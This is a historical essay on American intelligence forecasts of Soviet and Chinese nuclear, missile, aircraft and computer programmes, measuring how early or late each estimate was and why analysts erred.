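The analysts expected slippage mainly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, bought up sources elsewhere, and from April 1946 the United States restricted exports of equipment that could help to produce uranium. Groves told a meeting on the Trust's work that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. According to the minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, attendees also heard that using the low-grade ore there would take a revolution in extraction technique.

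The Soviets could use low-grade uranium ore, though it took more work. By 1946 they were mining it in the Urals. Western analysts had no direct evidence of those mines and relied on prewar geological surveys.

The analysts did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By January the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity. American companies made three to five tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make about 60 tons of metal. Later in 1947 a source at Bitterfeld provided papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium.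 An American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for a reactor.

In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium suggested two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They dismissed the idea because they estimated from the geology that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserve, and they concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this hubris, since nobody had considered that the ore estimate might be wrong.

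According to Lowenhaupt, his section collected everything it could about the Bitterfeld calcium and used the figures in the estimates of 1948 and 1949, where they repeatedly conflicted with the ore figures. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the estimate based on ore gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts saw the conflict and mostly relied on the ore figures. Lowenhaupt's account contradicts the common claim that the CIA ignored the Bitterfeld evidence, and it differs from that of Steury, who finds it incredible that analysts paid the evidence so little attention.

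Even the ore figures don't justify a date as late as 1953. Analysts estimated in 1949 that two American-type reactors would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year after that. The 514 tons of oxide that analysts credited to the Soviets in 1947 contained well over 400 tons of uranium, enough to fill both reactors twice. The first Soviet production reactor produced only 100 megawatts, a fifth of what the analysts had assumed for the pair. An ore shortage would have limited how many bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, but it was a weak reason to expect the first one to take several years longer.

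The July 1948 memorandum contains a similar mistake. If the CIA expected the first bomb in 1953 because uranium was scarce, it should have moved that date when it raised its estimates of Soviet reserves and of the future stockpile, but it didn't. The British also based their forecast mainly on uranium, and their date of January 1951 was 16 months too late, compared with 46 months for the CIA's.

Other beliefs also suggested that a Soviet bomb would come late. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported the government's view that the Soviets lacked engineers, machine tools and productive workers. In April 1949 the sociologist Lewis Feuer argued that Marxist philosophy had held back Soviet physics, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* devoted its May issue to the Soviet purge of genetics. Houghton thinks such opinions contributed to the underestimate.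 They may have made 1953 seem plausible, but the July 1948 memorandum doesn't mention them.

### Where the error came from

The estimate made in June 1947 is the easiest to check because the analysts explained how they reached it. They assumed the Soviets had a small pilot reactor at that date, added the 31 months the Americans had taken to get from that stage to a bomb, and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit".

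The first Soviet reactor had in fact started at 6 p.m. on 25 December 1946, as Lowenhaupt learnt from a Soviet book published in 1967. In February 1947 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld new and much more realistic purity requirements for the calcium, because they now had a working reactor. The analysts noticed the change at the time but thought it came from experiments with a small mock-up.

The test came 32 months after the reactor started, compared with 31 in the American case, so the true pace factor was about 1.03. The figures below come from applying the signed-error formula to the main estimates, using both true values. They are in months, and a plus sign means the estimate was too late.

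| Estimate | Assumed start | Error from the start | Error from the pace | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | June 1947 | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Mid-1950 | late 1947 | +11 | −1 | +10 |
| Mid-1953 | late 1947 | +11 | +35 | +46 |

The late 1947 start is partly an inference. Lowenhaupt recalled a general feeling in 1948 and 1949 that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, and said that this was crucial to the earliest date. Counting back 31 months from mid-1950 gives the end of November 1947, which fits his recollection. The CIA gave no such calculation for mid-1953. If the start is kept at June 1947, five of the 46 months come from the start date and 41 from the pace.

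On either reading, dating the reactor too late added a few months to the analysts' error, and assuming that the Soviets would be slow added about three years or more. Their most probable date implies a pace factor of 2.2 with the later start and 2.4 with the earlier one, close to what Carpenter had suggested in 1945. A forecast that assumed the American pace, with no adjustment for Soviet ore, workers or ideology, would have missed the test by four months.

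The test also came before the analysts' "absolute lower limit", which assumed that a pilot reactor would start in June 1947 and that the Soviets would then match the American pace. The reactor started earlier than that, and the pace was almost exactly the American one.

### What Steury and Houghton get right

Steury concludes that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline" for the Soviet bomb because it made no allowance for what the Soviets gained from published information, espionage and German scientists, or from knowing that a bomb would work. This is hard to accept as a comment on the final number, because the American interval was right to within about a month and the CIA went wrong when it departed from that interval.

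It is much stronger as a comment on the reasoning. Nobody in 1947 had good grounds to expect the Soviets to match the American pace. They had advantages that the Americans had lacked, but they also had poor ore and an economy damaged by war, and these happened to cancel out almost exactly. The analysts counted the handicaps and discounted the advantages, so they could only adjust their forecast toward a later date. They thought that the lack of good ore outweighed any help from spies or German scientists, and until at least 1950 the CIA believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

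The fit also depends on the starting milestone. Physicists in both countries could read about fission from early 1939. The Americans tested their first bomb about six and a half years later and the Soviets more than ten and a half years later, which gives a pace factor of 1.6. Measured from each country's first reactor, the pace factor is 1.03. The Soviets were late to make the bomb a priority, but once they had a reactor they moved about as fast as the Americans had. Even a valid timeline for this last stage would have been a poor guide to the whole programme.

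In War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Houghton instead calls Groves's 20-year forecast a classic case of mirror imaging, because Groves assumed the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. That assumption explains much of what Groves said. For example, he told readers in 1948 that the gas diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings, but the Soviets did not need such a plant to make their first bomb.

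The analysts made a smaller mistake of the same kind when they failed to infer that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that uses graphite to slow its neutrons. The calcium met the strict purity requirements of such a reactor. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities, so this hinted at graphite. But the Americans had learnt to make very pure uranium and used it in both types, and Lowenhaupt says his colleagues assumed the Soviets might do the same. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the CIA knew of large-scale Soviet production of heavy water but not of the decision to make plutonium with graphite. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

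Mirror imaging can't explain why the predicted delay was so long, though. A forecaster who expected the Soviets to do as the Americans did would also have assumed the American pace and predicted a bomb in early 1950. Groves assumed that the Soviets would need the same factories, but his forecast was years longer because he also assumed that they couldn't build them.

It was sometimes right to expect the Soviets to follow the American route. They built a graphite reactor, made plutonium and tested a plutonium bomb, as the Americans had. After the test, one senator asked how they could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way" without help. Part of the answer emerged a few months later with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets inside the Manhattan Project.

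### Espionage and the limits of one case

Burr says that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, which is a historians' estimate that cannot be tested. If it is right, an unaided Soviet Union would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. January 1950 would then have been seven to 19 months too early, and the British date would have fallen inside the range. Mid-1953 would still have been about two to three years too late.

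So some national discount may have been justified for a Soviet programme without espionage, but only about a third to two-thirds of the discount the CIA applied. The CIA was forecasting the actual programme, which had help from spies. Rafferty had told the Interim Committee in 1945 that stolen information could cut the time needed for his own kind of plant from ten years to three, so American officials could have considered from the start that espionage might matter a great deal.

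The seven wrong dates in the CIA's table count as roughly one observation when looking for a general bias, because the same small group of analysts repeated one judgement with small changes and the other American agencies endorsed it. People also remember this case because the forecasts were so badly wrong, and one would expect a famous intelligence failure to show a large error.

Historians disagree about what caused the error. In a later book, Houghton blames the break-up of Groves's centralised intelligence organisation after the war. In the roundtable, Jackson and colleagues find that unconvincing, and Timothy McDonnell puts more weight on lack of access, since American agents could hardly get near Soviet laboratories. Lack of access explains why the analysts dated the first reactor too late, but not why they preferred 1953 to 1950 when they knew so little. Gallagher's view that officials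 wanted to believe in a slow Soviet programme would explain that preference, though it is harder to prove.

A few years earlier, the Americans had overestimated the German bomb programme. American scientists admired German physics and feared that Germany was ahead of the Manhattan Project when it was well behind. Joshua Rovner points out in the roundtable that officials, including Groves, played down signs that there was no large German programme, because missing a real one would have been so much worse. Groves and some of the same staff then studied the Soviet Union and underestimated it. They had become confident that there was no German bomb only when Allied troops reached the German scientists and their laboratories, and they had no such access in the Urals.

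## Chinese nuclear weapons and missiles since 1960

American analysts both underestimated and overestimated China's weapons programmes, sometimes in the same document.

### Plutonium at Baotou, uranium at Lanzhou

China exploded its first nuclear device at Lop Nor, in its far west, on 16 October 1964. Seven weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had agreed that a test would probably not come until after the end of the year. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate dated 26 August, gives their reasons.

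Photographs from earlier that month showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, with bunkers under construction nearby. The analysts were now sure this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months. But they didn't believe China would have anything to test there. The only Chinese reactor they knew of that could make plutonium for a bomb was a small one at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. They thought it had probably started in early 1964, or possibly in late 1963. They allowed at least 18 months from the reactor's start to a finished device, so they put the earliest possible date at mid-1965.

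As with the Soviet bomb, analysts had estimated the bomb's date by counting forward from a reactor, which would make the plutonium. American scientists analysed the fallout and found that the device had instead used uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so the reactor was irrelevant. Burr recounts in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (2000) that this startled the analysts, who had for several years predicted a plutonium device.

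American analysts expected China to start with plutonium partly because the earlier nuclear powers all had (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). The discovery of the Baotou site in 1963 seemed to confirm that expectation. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (July 1963) noted that Britain and France had made their first plutonium in air-cooled reactors like the one analysts saw at Baotou, and that much of the design data had been public since 1955.

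The four earlier nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first bombs, which was a decent reason to expect China to do the same. But the analysts also had photographs of a plant at Lanzhou that could enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. They judged that making weapon-grade uranium would require at least twice the floor area of the plant's main building, so they expected China to have none before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969. Burr reports that Lanzhou was making it by late 1963. Anyone who accepted the floor-area argument would have ruled out a uranium bomb before 1966, even without considering what earlier countries had done. The mistake about Lanzhou therefore probably did more harm to the forecast than the analogy with those countries, though the analogy gave the analysts little reason to recheck their judgment of the plant.

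They were also wrong about plutonium, which they expected too early. In July 1963 they thought Baotou could supply plutonium for a test device in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese met a normal number of difficulties. But *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) quotes a July 1965 report in which China's nuclear ministry said it had no plutonium. The weapon designers did not expect any until 1968. The analysts expected uranium about five years too late and plutonium about three years too early, and together these errors produced an almost exactly correct date for the first test.

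By August 1964 US analysts had learnt that builders were still at work at Baotou in September 1963, so they pushed back their estimated dates for the reactor's start and therefore for the test. The new information made the forecast less accurate because the bomb's fissile material came from a different plant. The analysts admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device, but explained that Chinese programmes often developed unevenly and that such a remote site needed a long lead time. The CIA had similarly explained away the evidence of the Bitterfeld calcium when it conflicted with the figures for Soviet ore.

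Other forecasts were more accurate. In late 1962, when a draft estimate put China's first nuclear test "some years later" than 1963, Air Force intelligence dissented and predicted 1963 or 1964. In September 1964, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that most of the evidence suggested otherwise, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that a test might come soon.

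The CIA's scientific intelligence office abandoned the August judgement one day before the explosion. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), a memorandum to the agency's deputy director, said that a test could happen at any time. The office was still focused on plutonium and had only found signs that Baotou might have started earlier than it had thought. It still dismissed Lanzhou as only partly complete.

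Even the fallout did not settle the question of Lanzhou. In the CIA's February 1965 estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, the agencies supposed that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that an electromagnetic plant had finished the job. The Americans had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in a similar sequence, but no one had found such a plant in China.

### The hydrogen bomb

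A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which releases far more energy. China moved from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any country before it.

| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 88 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 75 |
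| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 61 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 or 17 June 1967 | 26 or 32 |

The Chinese date depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The December device had two stages, but its designers deliberately limited the explosion to about 100 kilotons. In June a bomber dropped a full-sized version that yielded 3.3 megatons. Zhang says many Chinese experts count the December test, while Western writers usually count the one in June. Counting the less advanced "layer-cake" bomb of August 1953 also shortens the Soviet interval, to about 47 months, but China is still the fastest.

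A forecast that assumed China would take as long as the United States to get from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb would have predicted a Chinese hydrogen bomb in early 1972, four and a half to five years too late. China's actual pace factor, its interval divided by the American one, was 0.30 or 0.37, depending on which test counts as its first hydrogen bomb. Assuming the American pace would have been nearly right for the Soviet fission bomb.

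Some of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. American leaders gave the hydrogen bomb little priority until President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, and they had one 33 months later. Chinese physicists set up a group to study the theory in December 1960, nearly four years before their country's first fission test. China had its hydrogen bomb in June 1967, six and a half years after the group was formed, so it doesn't look unusually fast when measured from these dates.

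The Chinese also found little to copy. In Zhang's account, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and learnt only that the physicist Edward Teller had had a brilliant idea. They got a better clue from photographs of foreign missiles, because a long, thin warhead could not contain a large sphere like the layer-cake bomb. They had also obtained some information about that Soviet design, and spent much of 1964 and 1965 finding out that it would not lead to the bomb they wanted. Yu Min, a theorist who had worked on the problem since 1961, found a design that worked in the autumn of 1965. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible must have helped, but studying the Soviet design may have delayed them.

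In February 1965, the CIA and other US intelligence agencies thought it unlikely that China would have a deliverable thermonuclear weapon "for several years". A Chinese bomber dropped one in a test 28 months later, in June 1967. "Several years" is too vague to score as right or wrong, but most readers would have expected a longer wait.

Chinese officials also expected the hydrogen bomb to take longer than it did. Liu Jie, the minister in charge, told Premier Zhou Enlai in November 1964 that it would probably take three to five years. In the same month as the American estimate, his ministry set 1968 as the target for a test. Liu said this would make China the fastest of the nuclear powers, so he was using foreign timelines as well. The American error is weak evidence of prejudice, because the people running the programme made a similar one.

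Press reports differ on how much China's June 1967 hydrogen bomb test surprised American officials. UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967), published on the day of the test, reported that officials called it "no surprise if true". The next day, *Peking Test Blast a Surprise to U.S* (Finney, 1967), in the *New York Times*, reported that officials were somewhat surprised, that the test had come sooner than intelligence officials generally expected, and that they had no specific warning. Both reports could be accurate. American monitors had detected thermonuclear material in earlier Chinese tests, so officials knew a hydrogen bomb was coming, but not that it would come so soon.

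UPI also reported that France was not expected to test a hydrogen bomb until the early 1970s. France tested one in August 1968, at least 16 months sooner. Contempt for communist science cannot easily explain this underestimate, because France was a Western ally.

### Missiles that came early and missiles that came late

In July 1963 the analysts thought that China would need three or four years after its first nuclear test to make a warhead small enough for a missile. This was partly because they expected Baotou to produce enough plutonium for only one or two bombs a year, and testing to use up most of it. Their mistake about uranium had therefore affected this forecast too. China tested a medium-range missile with a nuclear warhead in October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test.

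China began to deploy that missile, the DF-2, in the same autumn, and American intelligence missed it. The DF-2 was mobile and hard for satellites to find. Burr describes a State Department note of May 1968 in which analysts tried to explain why a forecast of deployment in 1967 had apparently been too early. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought China had not intended to deploy the missile in 1966. The forecast had been slightly late, so analysts who checked it against what they knew at the time would have wrongly concluded that it was too early.

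Forecasts of when China would have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from China, were too early. The CIA's *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (September 1968) assumed at least three years of flight testing, as in the Soviet and American programmes. On that assumption, China could have its first operational ICBMs in early 1972 if tests began around the end of 1968. The analysts thought a later date more likely, perhaps by two or three years, because of China's record and its political and economic condition.

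The CIA concluded that access to other countries' pioneering work, and to Western and Japanese equipment, did not make up for China's small pool of trained people and lack of modern factories. Analysts had reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet bomb and been badly wrong. This time they were right that these weaknesses would slow progress, but China's first ICBMs became operational in 1981, even later than the CIA had expected.

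If we take mid-1974 as the analysts' likely date and mid-1981 as the actual one, their error of 84 months has two parts. They expected flight tests to begin 32 months before China first flew a missile of this kind, over a reduced range, in September 1971. If all the delay they added belongs to the testing stage, the other 52 months came from underestimating how long testing would take. They assumed a pace factor of about 1.8, but it was actually about 3.3. Without a national discount, their forecast would have been more than nine years too early.

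Forecasters repeatedly moved the date later. Early estimates gave 1971. The CIA's *Communist China's Strategic Missile Program and Communist China's Nuclear Program* gave 1973 as the most likely year, on the assumption that booster tests would begin by the end of 1969. After the flight of September 1971, an American handbook, *Peoples Republic of China*, gave late 1974 as the earliest date and a year or two later as more probable. Only the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1974 came close, with "probably not until 1979 or later".

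The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state, explains some of the delay. It began in 1966, and State Department analysts recognised two years later that it had seriously disrupted research. In early 1967 the CIA thought the ICBM test range was nearly complete, but major new construction began within months. The agency considered poor management, caused partly by political turmoil, as one explanation. The Cultural Revolution disrupted work on the hydrogen bomb less, because the ministry had chosen Yu Min's design in December 1965, a few months before the upheaval. This fits Hymans's view that political interference can slow a weapons programme. Within the same 20 years, China took about a third as long as the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb and about three times as long to develop an ICBM.

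Some officials had policy reasons to portray a larger threat. Nine days before China's 1964 nuclear test, a Pentagon office wrote that China would be able to destroy New York, Washington and other American cities by 1975. State Department officials were already worried about that office's exaggerations.

The American military command for the Pacific also overestimated China's warheads. Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) reports that the command thought China might be able to accumulate 300 to 550 warheads by mid-1973, two to four times as many as in unofficial estimates from 1996. Those estimates would put the true figure at roughly 140 to 150. The comparison is rough because the command estimated how many warheads China could make, and outsiders produced the later count without access to Chinese records. The command also listed three ICBMs as part of China's missile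 force in 1972, nine years before such missiles became operational.

### Submarines and stealth fighters

Most of the known errors from the 1990s onward are underestimates. The Washington Times (2005) described a classified review by current and former intelligence officials, which found that American agencies had missed more than a dozen Chinese military developments in ten years. These included a long-range cruise missile and the Yuan-class submarine, which the agencies learnt about from photographs on the internet. The reviewers blamed Chinese secrecy. Critics said that analysts had dismissed evidence they already had, and accused the reviewers of protecting their colleagues.

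A list of surprises can't show how often analysts were right, or how often they predicted weapons that never appeared. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff report for a US congressional commission, also selected its four weapons because people had called them surprises. Even so, it found "no universal trends". American analysts had missed the Yuan submarine and underestimated how quickly China would develop an anti-ship ballistic missile, but they had known about China's anti-satellite weapon before its 2007 test.

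The fourth weapon was the J-20 stealth fighter. Analysts had expected prototype tests in 2012, but it flew on 11 January 2011. A few days before that flight, when photographs of the aircraft were already online, a reporter reminded Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US naval intelligence, that Secretary of Defense Robert Gates had predicted about 18 months earlier that no Chinese stealth fighter would appear until 2020 (transcript in Defense Writers Group, 2011).

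If Gates meant a first flight, his forecast was about nine years too late. He more likely meant an aircraft in service. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Blinded by Beijing* (2012), officials said that the Pentagon had stopped buying its own F-22 stealth fighter because of intelligence that China would not deploy the J-20 until the 2020s. China's defence ministry announced in September 2017 that the J-20 had entered service, so on this reading his forecast was a little over two years too late.

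Dorsett told the reporters that "we have been pretty consistent in underestimating" when Chinese weapons would arrive. He is a strong witness because he was partly responsible for the work he was criticising. But he did not say how many times this had happened, and Chang and Dotson quote another remark in which he said that many assessments had been accurate and that "a handful of things" had been underestimated. He also doubted that China could yet use its new weapons together in a complex battle, so he did not think it was ahead of expectations in everything.

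Chang and Dotson argue that the forecasts were late because analysts had not noticed how much China's arms industry had improved. A large national discount was accurate in the 1980s, but analysts kept applying one when it no longer fit. They also neglected Chinese technical journals, where they could have found evidence of the change.

### The errors side by side

Where a forecast gives a range, so does the error. The plutonium row uses the date that Chinese designers expected in 1965.

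| Forecast made | Event | Estimated date | Actual date | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1963 | Weapon-grade uranium | 1968–69 | late 1963 | +4 to +6 years |
| July 1963 | Plutonium device | late 1964 or 1965 | about 1968 | −2 to −4 years |
| July 1963 | First nuclear test | late 1964 or 1965 | October 1964 | 0 to +14 months |
| August 1964 | First nuclear test | after 1964 | October 1964 | +2 months or more |
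| July 1963 | Missile warhead | 3–4 years after first test | October 1966 | +1 to +2 years |
| February 1965 | Medium-range missiles deployed | 1967 or 1968 | autumn 1966 | +3 to +27 months |
| February 1965, by China | Full-sized hydrogen bomb | 1968 | June 1967 | +6 to +18 months |
| October 1964, Pentagon office | ICBM | 1975 | 1981 | −6 years |
| 1960s | ICBM | 1971 | 1981 | −10 years |
| September 1968 | ICBM | 1974–75 | 1981 | −6 to −7 years |
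| about 1969 | ICBM | 1973 | 1981 | −8 years |
| about 1972 | ICBM | 1975–76 | 1981 | −5 to −6 years |
| 1974 | ICBM | 1979 or later | 1981 | −2 years or less |
| 1974 | Missile able to reach Moscow | 1975 | 1981 | −6 years |
| before 2011 | J-20 first flight | 2012 | January 2011 | +12 to +23 months |
| 2009 | J-20 in service | 2020 | September 2017 | +27 months or more |

An average of the last column would mean little. The ICBM forecasts mostly repeat one judgement, the uranium error affected several of the forecasts above them, and the J-20 is in the table because it surprised people.

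Analysts borrowed two assumptions directly from earlier nuclear powers. They assumed that a first bomb would use plutonium, which helped make the August 1964 forecast of China's first bomb too late. They also assumed that three years of flight tests would be enough for an ICBM, which made the ICBM forecast too early. The errors about Lanzhou, the undetected DF-2 and the Yuan submarine came mostly from missing information. The J-20 forecasts appear to have been too late because analysts judged Chinese industry by its own past, an error that no comparison with an American timeline would have corrected.

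## Soviet missiles and computers, Iraqi weapons and Japanese computing

American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles were too high in the late 1950s, too low for most of the 1960s and too high again in the late 1970s. Estimates of Soviet computers predicted a long lag and seem to have been about right. Both records are evidence against the view that analysts consistently underestimate foreign technology.

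### The missile gap

From October 1954 to March 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, the agencies changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959. Garthoff puts the actual date in 1961, and even then the Soviets had fewer than the ten launchers that the American definition of "operational" required. The agencies had replaced a nearly correct estimate with one two or three years too early.

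Their forecasts of how many missiles would follow were much worse. The figures below come from Garthoff and count operational launchers.

| Estimate made | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | about 200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | did not reach 1,450 until 1971 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
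| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The first three forecasts predicted what people called the "missile gap". The analysts expected the Soviets to build ICBMs faster than the United States, so they were assuming a pace factor below 1, the opposite of a national discount. They had little direct evidence of deployment. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought this meant technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile was finished and already on its way to the launch sites. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM; Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one.

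In the same years, the analysts badly underestimated the number of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviets needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets ended up with 709. Garthoff attributes this error to mirror imaging. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance and called the other theatres "peripheral", but the Soviet Union had NATO's nuclear forces near its borders.

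### Wohlstetter's count of 51 predictions

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American strategist Wohlstetter tested the widespread belief that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Defense Secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards and compared each one with what the Soviets had deployed by the predicted date.

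| Weapon | Predictions | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average ratio of middle to actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

The ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles counted in them already existed or were under construction. For launchers that the Soviets had already begun, the estimates averaged 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. When Wohlstetter left those launchers out, he found that the Soviets had added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the forecast range implied, and twice as many submarine missiles. In the terms used for dates, the analysts had the starting point almost exactly right but underestimated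 the growth that followed.

Measured in years, the estimates also swung from too early to too late. The December 1957 estimate allowed for as many as 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. By Wohlstetter's figures, the Soviets passed that number between October 1966 and October 1967, so the top of the range was five to six years too early. The October 1964 estimate allowed for no more than 700 by mid-1970, but the Soviets passed 700 in 1967, nearly three years sooner.

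Wohlstetter thought each error had helped cause the next. Before Sputnik went up in 1957, officials had already learned in secret that the Soviets could test an ICBM sooner than expected. Sputnik exposed a similar mistake to the whole world, and officials overreacted by predicting hundreds of Soviet missiles. When those missiles didn't appear, they were publicly embarrassed again and began predicting too few. Many also believed a country needs only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and they assumed the Soviets agreed.

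The timing only roughly fits a reaction to the missile gap. If the low forecasts had been purely such a reaction, they should have appeared at once, but Garthoff shows that the estimates of September 1961 and July 1962 were still somewhat too high, and that the October 1963 estimate was right about the next two years. The belief about deterrence better explains why the low forecasts lasted so long, because new satellite photographs could not refute an assumption about what Soviet leaders would want five years later.

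Analogy with the United States would have produced a better forecast. The United States, which also said it wanted deterrence, had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. A forecast in 1964 that the Soviets would match that number would still have been too low for 1970, but much closer than 400 to 700. Yet the 1964 estimate said, without dissent, that the Soviets would not try to match the United States in the total number of missiles and bombers.

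People who believed in habitual overestimation still had several good replies to Wohlstetter:

- His count begins in February 1962, just after the worst overestimates. A count from 1957 would look far more mixed.
- He left out defensive missiles. In the late 1960s, national estimates allowed for up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Soviets built a single system around Moscow. A treaty later limited that system to 100 launchers, so no one can say how many they would have built without it.
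- Almost half of the predictions, 25 of 51, concern bombers, which the Americans expected the Soviets to retire. Keeping old aircraft is poor evidence of underrated technology.
- Launchers are only one measure of strength. The United States stopped adding them in 1967 and put several warheads on each missile instead. In 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviets' 6,000.

Wohlstetter also used political documents rather than intelligence estimates, but this matters less because Garthoff's figures from the estimates show the same shortfall. The 51 predictions come from about ten annual statements in which one department repeated much the same view, so they amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests. I don't read them as proof of a general bias, and neither did Wohlstetter, who wrote that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right".

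More important for foreign AI, the low forecasts had little to do with Soviet ability. Everyone knew by 1963 that the Soviets could build ICBMs, so forecasters had to estimate how many they would choose to build.

Estimates began to swing upward in the 1970s. In 1976, critics of the low forecasts persuaded the CIA's director to let an outside panel, known as Team B, write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also warned of a mobile system of defensive missiles, which the Soviets never deployed. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct influence on the official estimates, but that those of that period also generally overstated the threat.

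### Soviet computers

The Soviet computer industry is the closest precedent for the gap between American and Chinese AI. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced computers, the Soviets copied many American designs, and analysts expressed the resulting gap in years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the capability lag in hardware by comparing the dates on which American and Soviet customers first received civilian products that did the same job.

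| Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |

Other estimates gave similar figures. A passage in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology in general about five years behind the West, and some important parts of computing as much as 15 years behind the United States. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the hardware lag at four to ten years. *Time* reported that Western experts put the lag at three to ten years and did not think it was closing. These estimates probably share many sources, so their agreement adds little evidence.

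First-delivery dates made Soviet computing look more advanced than it was, because delivering even one machine counted. The CIA thought that taking quantity, quality and cost into account would add about four years to the mainframe lag. The Digital Equipment Corporation had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981, when a Soviet plant in Kiev was making about a thousand copies a year.

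Copying IBM's designs kept the Soviet lag in mainframes steady. The Soviets and their allies modelled their first family of mainframes, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360 and their second on its System/370, and both arrived seven to eight years after the originals. The Soviets were also five to ten years behind in building large software systems of their own, even though software was easier to copy than hardware. The CIA noted that engineers needed one to four years to work out how an American microprocessor was made, while a novice could duplicate a program immediately.

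The CIA also forecast that the American lead would grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986. For example, it expected the first Soviet 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985, seven years after the American one. The lag for the older 16-bit type was four to six years. It thought that the Soviets would have no supercomputer before 1985 but would probably build one within three years.

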